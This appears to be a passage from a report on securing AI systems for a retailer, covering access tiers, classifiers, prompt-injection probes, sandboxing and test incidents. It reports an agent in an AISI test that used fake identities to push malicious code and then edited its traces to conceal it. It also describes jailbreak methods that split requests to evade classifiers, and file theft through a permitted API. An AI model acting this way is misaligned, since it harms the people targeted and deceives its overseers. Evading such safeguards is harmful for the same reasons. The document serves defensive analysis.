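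Anthropic admitted eleven partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more organisations. The criterion in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

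Early access gave the first partners a head start. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the partners had limited time to fix what they found. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, which more access to the model only partly relieves.

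In October Anthropic moved from a list of partners to tiers that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
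| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An applicant for Red Team Access needs more, such as background checks on staff and proof of past testing work. Once approved, an organisation should authorise by role, giving each team only the tier its work requires and everyone else no access.

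The tiers no longer decide who gets the underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model. Anthropic developed Fable for broader release, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, while Mythos is for vetted organisations.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Large banks and security firms dominate the list of early members in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), though OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits, partly for teams that secure open-source software. Since August the programme has had two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work and is open to individuals who verify their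 identity and use a physical security key. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for authorised attacks, but only organisations may apply for it. Members may use either level only for internal work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much the level of access matters for requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. The test gives little evidence of how often Blue members still get refusals in ordinary defensive work, because the requests were for the kind of work Red is meant to support.

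### The defenders left outside

These programmes leave out many defenders. In June, when Anthropic had announced about 200 partners, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Fortune (2026) reports that during an emergency at Hugging Face, the security team first tried a leading US company's model, whose guardrails blocked the work, and then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face complained that the commercial models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's threat research group, argues more generally that refusals delay defenders during an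 incident, while attackers use models without such constraints.

This is good evidence against refusing everyone alike, but weaker evidence against vetting, because vetting gives the supplier information about the user that the request alone can't provide. But even a two-day review is too slow for a team responding to a break-in, so the retailer's security staff should apply for Defense Access before they need it.

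Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, objects to the restrictions themselves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only a few months behind the closed ones, and attackers can strip out their safety training. Attackers are also unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams can watch and block them there. Saxe would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available and monitor their use. The argument is weakest during the few months before open models catch up, when a closed model can find flaws that no open model can. Anthropic forecast in June that its lead would run out between December 2026 and June 2027, so the case for limiting access to a short list of partners was always temporary.

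Individual researchers still have the most reason to complain, because they can't apply for Red and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models for Blue members. Defenders can also lose access for reasons they don't control. For example, a US export control directive forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 altogether, though Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations.

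Vetting does not keep out every attacker. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A criminal who can't pass the checks has a reason to steal the account of someone who has passed them. This risk explains the use of physical keys and why Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

### Coverage of the retailer's risks

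Access controls work best against outsiders who need many attempts. They prevent misuse by anyone who can't get an account, and they make it harder to copy the classifier or find payments it fails to catch. They also make it harder for a customer to coax the model into giving a refund, since the customer gets fewer tries and risks losing the account, but they don't help if the first story works. They do nothing against an instruction hidden in an email, because the attacker needs only one message and no account.

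Access controls prevent almost none of the misbehaviour covered in this report. RAND lists restricting a model's interface to authorised users as a control against excessive agency, but that would not help the retailer, whose agent tries a password from an order note while serving a customer who logged in properly. Vetting by suppliers has the same limitation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself operated the model and would have passed any identity check. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment".

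Access controls can still record which agent acted and for whom, and limit runaway loops. OWASP recommends limiting how many tool calls, outgoing requests and steps an agent may make in a session, then stopping it cleanly and alerting staff when it reaches a limit. Suppose the email service delivers a message but returns an error, and the agent keeps resending it. With a cap of 20 tool calls per conversation, the customer receives at most 20 copies instead of several hundred by morning. The cap does not prevent a single refund to the wrong person, an invented policy or a classifier from misjudging phone buyers.

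Careful setup by the retailer slightly reduces two of the behavioural risks. If the employee had pasted a ten-minute token into the order note instead of an administrator password, the token would probably have expired before the agent found it. A login can also distinguish between two customers named Ms Patel, provided the refund tool takes the customer number from the login and ignores any name the model supplies.

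## Screening what goes into the model

Even when a sender is authorized, the retailer can check what the request contains. An input screen does this by comparing the request with a reference. For the fraud classifier, the reference is usually the training data. For a language model, it is a description of forbidden requests or examples of typical hidden instructions.

### Orders unlike the training data

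OWASP recommends checking whether an input is "odd", meaning very different from the training data or invalid. This check doesn't need a description of an attack. For numerical tables such as the retailer's orders, OWASP suggests measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average while accounting for features that usually rise and fall together.

Suppose the retailer looks at just two features of its past orders. The average order is for £120 and three items, with standard deviations of £60 and one item. The correlation r between the two is 0.8, because people who buy more clothes usually spend more. If an order lies a standard deviations from the average in price and b in number of items, its distance D follows from

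$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2rab + b^2}{1 - r^2}$$

| Order | a | b | Distance ignoring the correlation | D | Held if the limit is 3.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £240 for five items | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | No |
| £240 for two items | 2 | −1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | Yes |
| £720 for one phone | 10 | −2 | 10.2 | 19.4 | Yes |
| £180 for four items, on a stolen card | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | No |

If we ignore the correlation, the five-item order looks more unusual than the two-item one, although it is only a large basket. With D, the two-item order looks more unusual, because few customers pay so much for so few clothes.

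OWASP advises choosing the limit by running the check on normal use and finding the level where the false-alarm rate is still acceptable. If the retailer can accept holding 1% of honest orders, it sorts 10,000 honest orders by distance and sets the limit where 100 lie above it. For bell-shaped data, this limit is about 3.0.

The phone order is legitimate, but the screen holds it because the classifier has never been trained on an order like it and its output would be a guess. This is the distribution shift on the retailer's list, and the screen can reveal it with the first phone sold, weeks before any bank reverses a payment. The screen would also hold a clumsy thief's order for forty identical coats. It helps with both kinds of risk because it flags unusual orders whatever their cause, so a member of staff has to tell them apart. OWASP notes that "Not all anomalous input is malicious, and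 not all malicious input is anomalous."

The order on the stolen card is malicious but not anomalous, because the fraudster picked a basket that resembles everybody else's. OWASP warns that this kind of screen often fails against evasion for that reason. Lowering the limit enough to catch this order, to below 1.1, would also hold more than half of the retailer's honest orders.

Shift can also make the screen flag more orders than staff can check properly. At 1,000 orders a day, staff normally check about 10. If phones grow to 150 orders a day, they check about 160, and they will soon start approving phone orders without a proper check, including those made with stolen cards. OWASP suggests letting the model process new but harmless inputs if it can probably handle them. That would be risky here, because phones are easy to resell and the classifier learned to detect fraud from coat orders.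 The retailer should send phone orders to staff or apply simple fixed rules until it has enough examples to retrain the classifier.

A simpler screen uses the classifier's own confidence. A fraud score of 0.52 is very uncertain, while 0.03 and 0.97 are both confident. The retailer could send every order scoring between 0.35 and 0.65 to staff, even though its ordinary threshold of 0.8 would let those orders pass. OWASP notes that the method assumes a model is more confident about inputs that resemble its training data. That assumption can fail badly. A classifier that learned to associate high prices with fraud may give the £720 phone a score of 0.97, so the screen would not flag it even though the classifier has no experience of such orders. The screen also misses successful evasion, because the stolen-card order gets a score of 0.05, which counts as high confidence that the order is honest.

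OWASP also lists screens designed to detect evasion. One runs the model on the original input and on a slightly distorted copy, then compares the results. The retailer could round the price to the nearest £50 and the account's age to the nearest year. If an order for £199 scores 0.3 and the rounded version scores 0.85, someone may have tuned the price to get under a boundary the classifier learned. An attacker who knows about the second run can look for an order that passes both. The screen also misses a fraudster who shops like a good customer, because rounding would barely change the order's score.

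### Classifiers trained from written rules

Distance from past examples is less useful for spotting misuse of a language model, because a dangerous request may be written in plain, polite English and an unusual one may be harmless. The screen has to judge what the request is for. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains separate models to judge requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

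The training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sets out what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the other. Anthropic then makes the training examples in four steps:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes requests across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
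2. Software varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaking techniques.
3. A model that has descriptions of earlier jailbreaks generates new ones.
4. Anthropic adds harmless requests and answers, which it collected from contractors rather than from its users.

The method lets a developer cover a new danger before anyone causes harm, by rewriting the rules and generating new examples. Listing permitted content matters as much as listing restricted content, because otherwise the classifier tends to refuse anything that mentions chemistry.

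The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. The answer classifier rescored the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and cut it off when the score crossed a threshold. Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, techniques that each work on most questions in a field, because a novice would need help with many steps to build a weapon.

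Anthropic tested two versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. For the first, a prototype, it invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be usable. The evidence for the later, practical version comes from an automated test, in which it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

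### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the question. Each classifier then had only half of the evidence. These tricks have a drawback for the attacker, because they also make the model worse at the science. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two such attacks on hard science questions, and the model's accuracy dropped from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

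The 2026 successor therefore uses a classifier that checks the answer in the context of the question. This needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a screen that needs less compute in front of it. The final version of that screen is a probe, a simple formula that reuses numbers the main model computes while writing its answer. At each token, the probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds them up and turns the total into a probability of harm. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

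Each training label applies to a whole conversation, but many harmful conversations begin harmlessly. An ordinary training method would therefore penalize the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, and average its scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score doesn't cause an answer to be flagged.

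In use, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. The final score for these exchanges combines the scores from both, with 55% of the weight on the probe. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses a little computing time, and the user never notices it.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
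| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A bypass counts as serious here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

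The cost saving is large and convincing. Anthropic says the new system costs roughly 1% as much to run as the main model. The gain in robustness is harder to judge from so few bypasses. If the final system were only as strong as the one in the row above it, testers would be expected to find between one and two bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. Even at the older design's rate, the expected number would be fewer than four. Experts working outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row.

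Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so much of the drop probably comes from other changes in the models, rules and thresholds. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Still, 0.05% is only one refusal in 2,000 requests, which few users would ever notice.

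### Sending a flagged request to a weaker model

Refusing a request because of a false alarm denies help to a legitimate user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier flags a request as a possible attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can take the milder step of adding instructions that steer the reply, and that it stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

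When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user of the switch. Classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. This approach works when the danger comes from abilities the weaker model lacks. It would not help against a request for a scam email, which almost any model can write.

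A false alarm now gave the user a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer, so Anthropic could tolerate many more of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a small bypass usually reaches only material of little use to an attacker.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The finding led to the US export controls that took the model offline in June. Anthropic then showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the technique had therefore exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over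 99% of cases, though it acknowledged that the new version raised more false alarms during routine coding.

Two later changes made the safeguards intervene less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. With Fable 5.1 in September, users of the coding agent could expect about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this to a rule change that allowed the model to look for software flaws but not to write exploits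 for them. A lower false-alarm rate can mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that its owner has decided to permit more. A buyer comparing two versions should ask how much of the difference comes from each.

The retailer gets some of this protection from its supplier, but the supplier's rules cover weapons and hacking, not a customer who lies about a torn coat. The retailer could write its own short constitution that permits complaints and refund requests but restricts requests such as those for other people's orders or for bulk emails in the retailer's name. It could also copy the fallback by moving flagged conversations to a version of the agent that can answer questions but not issue refunds. The lie about the coat would still pass, because an honest customer with a torn coat would write the same message.

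### Scanning what the agent reads

Classifiers for dangerous requests mostly concern the user. A screen for prompt injection has to run every time a tool returns a result.

Anthropic uses a prompt-injection probe in Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the coding agent work without asking permission for each step. The probe scans files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before they reach the agent. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place and adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. A separate action classifier checks what the agent then tries to do.

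Suppose the retailer's wrapper runs such a probe on the document attached to Ms Patel's refund request, and the probe detects a passage addressed to the agent rather than the shop. The retailer then has to decide what to do with the document.

Blocking keeps the whole document away from the agent. This stops the attack if the probe was right, but a false alarm means the agent never sees Ms Patel's evidence. Removing only the suspicious passage keeps the rest, though the screen must then find exactly where the passage begins and ends. Removal works best on text that no honest customer needs, such as instructions in white letters on a white background, which the wrapper can remove by passing on only what a person would see on the page. Adding a warning leaves the document intact, but the agent still reads the instruction and may follow it.

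Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off between blocking flagged documents and passing them to the agent with a warning. Suppose the probe flags 90 of 100 documents with hidden instructions, and the agent obeys half of the instructions that arrive without a warning and a tenth of those that arrive with one. If the retailer blocks flagged documents, only the 10 unflagged ones reach the agent, and 5 attacks succeed. If it warns instead, 14 succeed, 5 from the unflagged documents and 9 from the flagged ones. But if the probe also wrongly flags 1% of 2,000 harmless documents, blocking loses 20 of them and warning loses none.

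Anthropic's choice of a warning makes sense for a coding agent, which may work unattended for hours and could get stuck if a file went missing. The retailer can do better by having staff open flagged attachments and answer the customer. This protects the model as well as blocking would, without losing the document, as long as there are 20 false alarms a day, not 500.

There could well be 500, because a support agent's inbox is harder to screen than a code project. An instruction to the reader is suspicious in a web page about software, but customers write to the retailer to give instructions, such as to cancel an order, send an item to their sister or ignore their last email. The probe has to detect whether the sender has any right to give the instruction, which may depend on facts that aren't in the text. A hidden instruction that resembles an ordinary customer's request is hard to detect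 for the same reason as the fraudster's ordinary-looking basket.

Little has been published on how often such probes fail. Anthropic gives error rates for auto mode's action classifier, but none for the probe on its own. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that the mode became the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August, and quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", with evaluations to follow. Making the mode the default shows that the company trusts the whole system, but it is little evidence of what the probe contributes. The probe also scans only what tools return, so it would have done nothing in Anthropic's internal exercise with the emailed prompt, where an employee pasted in the harmful instruction as their own request.

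### Harmless requests that end badly

Better training won't enable any of these screens to catch overeager actions, because there is no suspicious input to find. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. The request and the list of jobs were both reasonable. The fault was the agent's guess, which it made only after both inputs would have passed any screen.

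A screen also could not learn to block the requests that tend to end this way. Language models can respond differently to the same message, so "cancel my job" may lead to the right job being cancelled one time and the wrong one the next. A screen that examines only the message has to either block every instance of that request, which would stop mostly good work, or allow them all, including those that lead to mistakes.

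The retailer's misdirected refund is the same kind of failure, because the request is harmless and the agent then picks the wrong Ms Patel. Invented refund policies can also follow harmless requests, such as "can I return this after 40 days?"

Screening can help with one behavioural risk on the retailer's list, the password in the order note, if the retailer screens for sensitive content and not just hostile content. OWASP lists removing sensitive content from an input and continuing as one possible response. A simple filter could mask anything in an order note that resembles a password before the agent reads it. The filter wouldn't predict misuse, but the agent couldn't use a password that had been masked. The agent could still cancel Ms Patel's order when she only asked where her parcel was, because it doesn't need a password to do that.

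## Limiting what the system can reach

The support agent can cancel Ms Patel's order only because the retailer gave it a tool that cancels orders. Without that tool, the agent may still misread her question about the parcel, but it can't cancel anything. Limits like this reduce the damage the agent can do, whether it has made a poor judgement or an attacker has taken control of it.

### Permissions that ignore the reason for a request

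The usual starting point is least privilege. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants an agent's access to be narrow and brief. The centre tells organisations to consider what happens if an agent misunderstands its task, exceeds its scope or is manipulated. The same permission limit can address all three cases, because it applies regardless of why the agent attempts an action.

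If the order database receives a request for Mr Khan's order history during Ms Patel's conversation, it compares the customer number in the agent's token with the one on the record and returns an error because the two differ. It does this whether the request came from an instruction hidden in an attachment, or the agent copied a number wrongly, or the agent decided that Mr Khan's similar complaint would help it answer.

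Repeating a request for Mr Khan's record doesn't get it past the check either, unless the database has a bug or somebody has set it up wrongly. By contrast, attacks on the model itself are more likely to succeed when repeated. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

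Many organisations give AI systems too much access from the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. An agent might also delete the logs on its own to make room for the patch. It could not delete them in either case if it had no write access to them.

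The same guidance describes a scenario similar to the retailer's. An organisation connects an outside scheduling tool to its support agent, grants broad access at start-up and doesn't check permissions again. An attacker who takes over the tool can use the agent's old permissions on customer accounts, and move from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would have kept the attacker out of the customer accounts, and separating the agents would have blocked the move to billing and refunds.

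### Closing off the place where code runs

Tool permissions are not enough to limit an agent that runs its own code. If the retailer's agent writes short scripts to unpack attachments, for example, an unrestricted script can open any file its user account can open and contact any address on the internet.

An operating-system sandbox restricts one program and any programs it starts. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the rules whenever the program tries to open a file or a network connection. A container also gives the program its own view of files and processes. Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, though, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

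These barriers can be nested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a benchmark for testing whether agents can break out of containers. It runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes its container is still cut off from real systems.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out any secret keys it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Outgoing traffic therefore usually passes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved addresses and drops the rest.

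A proxy can also hold credentials so that the agent never has them. Claude Code's web version does this when the agent sends changes to a code repository:

1. The agent's software sends the change to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the change, for instance that it goes to the agreed branch of the project.
3. The proxy attaches the real access token and forwards the change to GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

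An attacker who takes over the sandbox, or an agent looking for a way around a login error, finds only the limited credential. Keeping the token outside the sandbox prevents its theft, but either one can still send any change that the proxy accepts, so the checks in step 2 determine how much harm they can do. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends a similar gateway for company agents, which would add a short-lived credential only after a policy check succeeds. The retailer's wrapper could do this with the key to the payment system.

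### Three arrangements compared

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates agents in three products. In its chat service, claude.ai, the code that Claude writes runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files are deleted when the session ends, along with any instructions an attacker saved in them. Agents with lasting memory lack this protection, because they reload saved instructions every time they start. But Claude can't work on files on the user's computer from inside the temporary container, and Anthropic has to protect its own systems and its other customers from whatever the code does.

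Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote to a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent may write inside the project folder without asking, while the network stays off by default. In Anthropic's internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%. This figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, though people who see fewer prompts may read each one more carefully. The drop also suggests that most of what the agent had been asking permission to do fitted within fairly tight limits.

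The sandbox is weaker where it allows exceptions. A process outside it decides for each command whether to enforce the limits, and a planted instruction or a careless approval can get a command to run without them. Claude Code also used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could therefore publish a project with a command in its settings that would run as soon as somebody opened the project. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in code that ran before the user agreed to anything, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

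Claude Cowork is for general office work, and few of its users can judge a technical command. Anthropic therefore put the agent in a virtual machine, a boundary that doesn't rely on users' judgment. The machine can access the folder the user chooses and Claude's settings folder, while passwords stay outside it. Users can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with write access but no deletion.

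In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine but kept the code that the agent executes inside it. Anthropic also moved out the tool programs that users install on their own computers, so the virtual machine no longer confines them.

| Arrangement | What it isolates | What it costs | What it leaves exposed |
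|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container (claude.ai) | The user's computer, and each session's files | Start-up of a container; no lasting workspace | Anthropic's servers, if the container fails |
| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Files outside the project, from changes; the network, by default | Little delay, but the user must understand commands | The project folder, and whatever the user approves |
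| Sealed virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | Everything on the computer except the shared folders | Start-up of a full virtual machine | The shared folders, and any tools or services the user connects |

Another drawback of the virtual machine, which surprised some of Anthropic's business customers, is that endpoint detection software can't inspect what happens inside it. Many companies install this software to monitor the programs on staff computers for signs of an intrusion. It detects Cowork only as a single process, so it would miss both an attacker copying files inside the virtual machine and an agent deleting them by mistake. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

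Anthropic advises matching the strength of the isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. The retailer's customers can't supervise its agent, and some of them want it to misbehave. A temporary container for each conversation suits this agent best, because it needs no files from anyone's computer and nothing from Ms Patel's attachment should remain when the next customer writes. The retailer would also lose less visibility than a Cowork customer, because its order and payment systems keep their own logs outside the container.

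### Data that leaves by a permitted route

Two of Anthropic's failures happened without any barrier breaking. In one, a staged phishing test, an employee unwittingly told Claude to send out cloud credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A limit that the user can lift gives no protection once the user has been deceived, so someone other than the user has to set the limit in advance. At the retailer, neither customers nor support staff should be able to widen the agent's access by asking.

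The other failure was the theft of files from a Cowork user's folder, in which hidden instructions included the attacker's own access key. Cowork's list of approved addresses included Anthropic's API, because the product can't work without it. Anyone with a key can upload files through that address. The proxy checked only the destination, so it let the files through to the attacker's account.

Anthropic had thought of its list of allowed addresses as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that session's own token. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer.

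The retailer's list would include its email service, which would let the agent send any text to anyone. A narrower tool would let the agent reply only to the person who wrote in, with no field for another address. But an attacker who writes in would still receive the reply, so the retailer also has to restrict what the agent can look up.

In the Cowork case, the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed, but the widely used hypervisors and containers did not. The retailer should therefore use the permission settings its database and payment provider already offer before writing its own. Established software can fail too. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in a package server, their only permitted network exit, and then broke into Hugging Face.

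### An agent with more reach than authority

In July 2026, agents at AISI went far beyond their task without breaking out of any containment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well seven models could attack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted without authorisation on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions against real people and organisations.

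Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

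AISI had isolated the agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out. It had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were authorised to attack only a simulated network, but they could reach the whole public internet, and a stronger virtual machine would not have changed that. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the barriers around it.

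A simple list of approved websites might not have stopped the agent's most serious action, which was submitting malicious code on GitHub. Programmers also download tools from GitHub, so approving the site for downloads could have allowed the submission too. AISI would have needed a proxy that permitted downloads but blocked posting, or its own copies of the tools.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The filters were off, and AISI can't be sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The incident is stronger evidence about access, because an attacker or a confused agent could have used the open connection just as easily.

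AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people. Doing so might have helped, but *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate's November 2026 guidance for such tests, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Instructions can also be wrong about what a system can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

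After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". The retailer can check whether its own limits meet that standard by trying to break them from inside the agent's container. A script run there should not be able to open an outside website, read Mr Khan's orders or refund £201 on one order without approval. The retailer should repeat the test after every change to the software.

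### Setting the retailer's limits

The £200 refund cap applies to the total refunded on each order, so the agent can't get around it by issuing two refunds of £150. An attacker could still spread refunds over many orders, so the retailer also needs a daily cap. If honest refunds come to about £10,000 a day, a cap of £15,000 leaves room for a busy day. An attacker could take at most £15,000 a day, but once the cap was reached, honest customers would have to wait for their refunds until staff stepped in.

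The agent gets read-only access to orders. A customer who wants to cancel receives a link to the cancellation page and cancels the order herself, which takes her a few seconds longer. When a customer is logged in, the lookup and refund tools accept only her own orders. Some customers buy without an account and later write by email. For them, the lookup tool takes a name and postcode and returns the items, price and status of one recent order, without addresses or past purchases.

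The container has no network connection except through the wrapper's tools. Even if the agent finds the administrator password in an order note, it can't use the password, because no tool has a field for one and the agent's scripts can't reach the database directly.

The fraud classifier has no tools, but its score affects customers' orders, and the retailer limits that effect by holding high-scoring payments for staff to check instead of refusing them. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags all 150 phone orders in a day. Refusing them would lose the honest sales among them, whereas holding them only delays the parcels. Staff would need 12.5 hours to check them all at five minutes each, so the retailer couldn't leave the classifier in this state for long. Holding high-scoring payments doesn't stop a fraudulent order that gets a low score.

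| Risk | Refund caps | Restricted order access | No network outside the tools | Payments held, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shaped to pass the classifier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Instructions hidden in an email | Limits stolen money | Limits leaked data | Limits leaked data | Nothing |
| Copying the classifier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Coaxed refund | Limits | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
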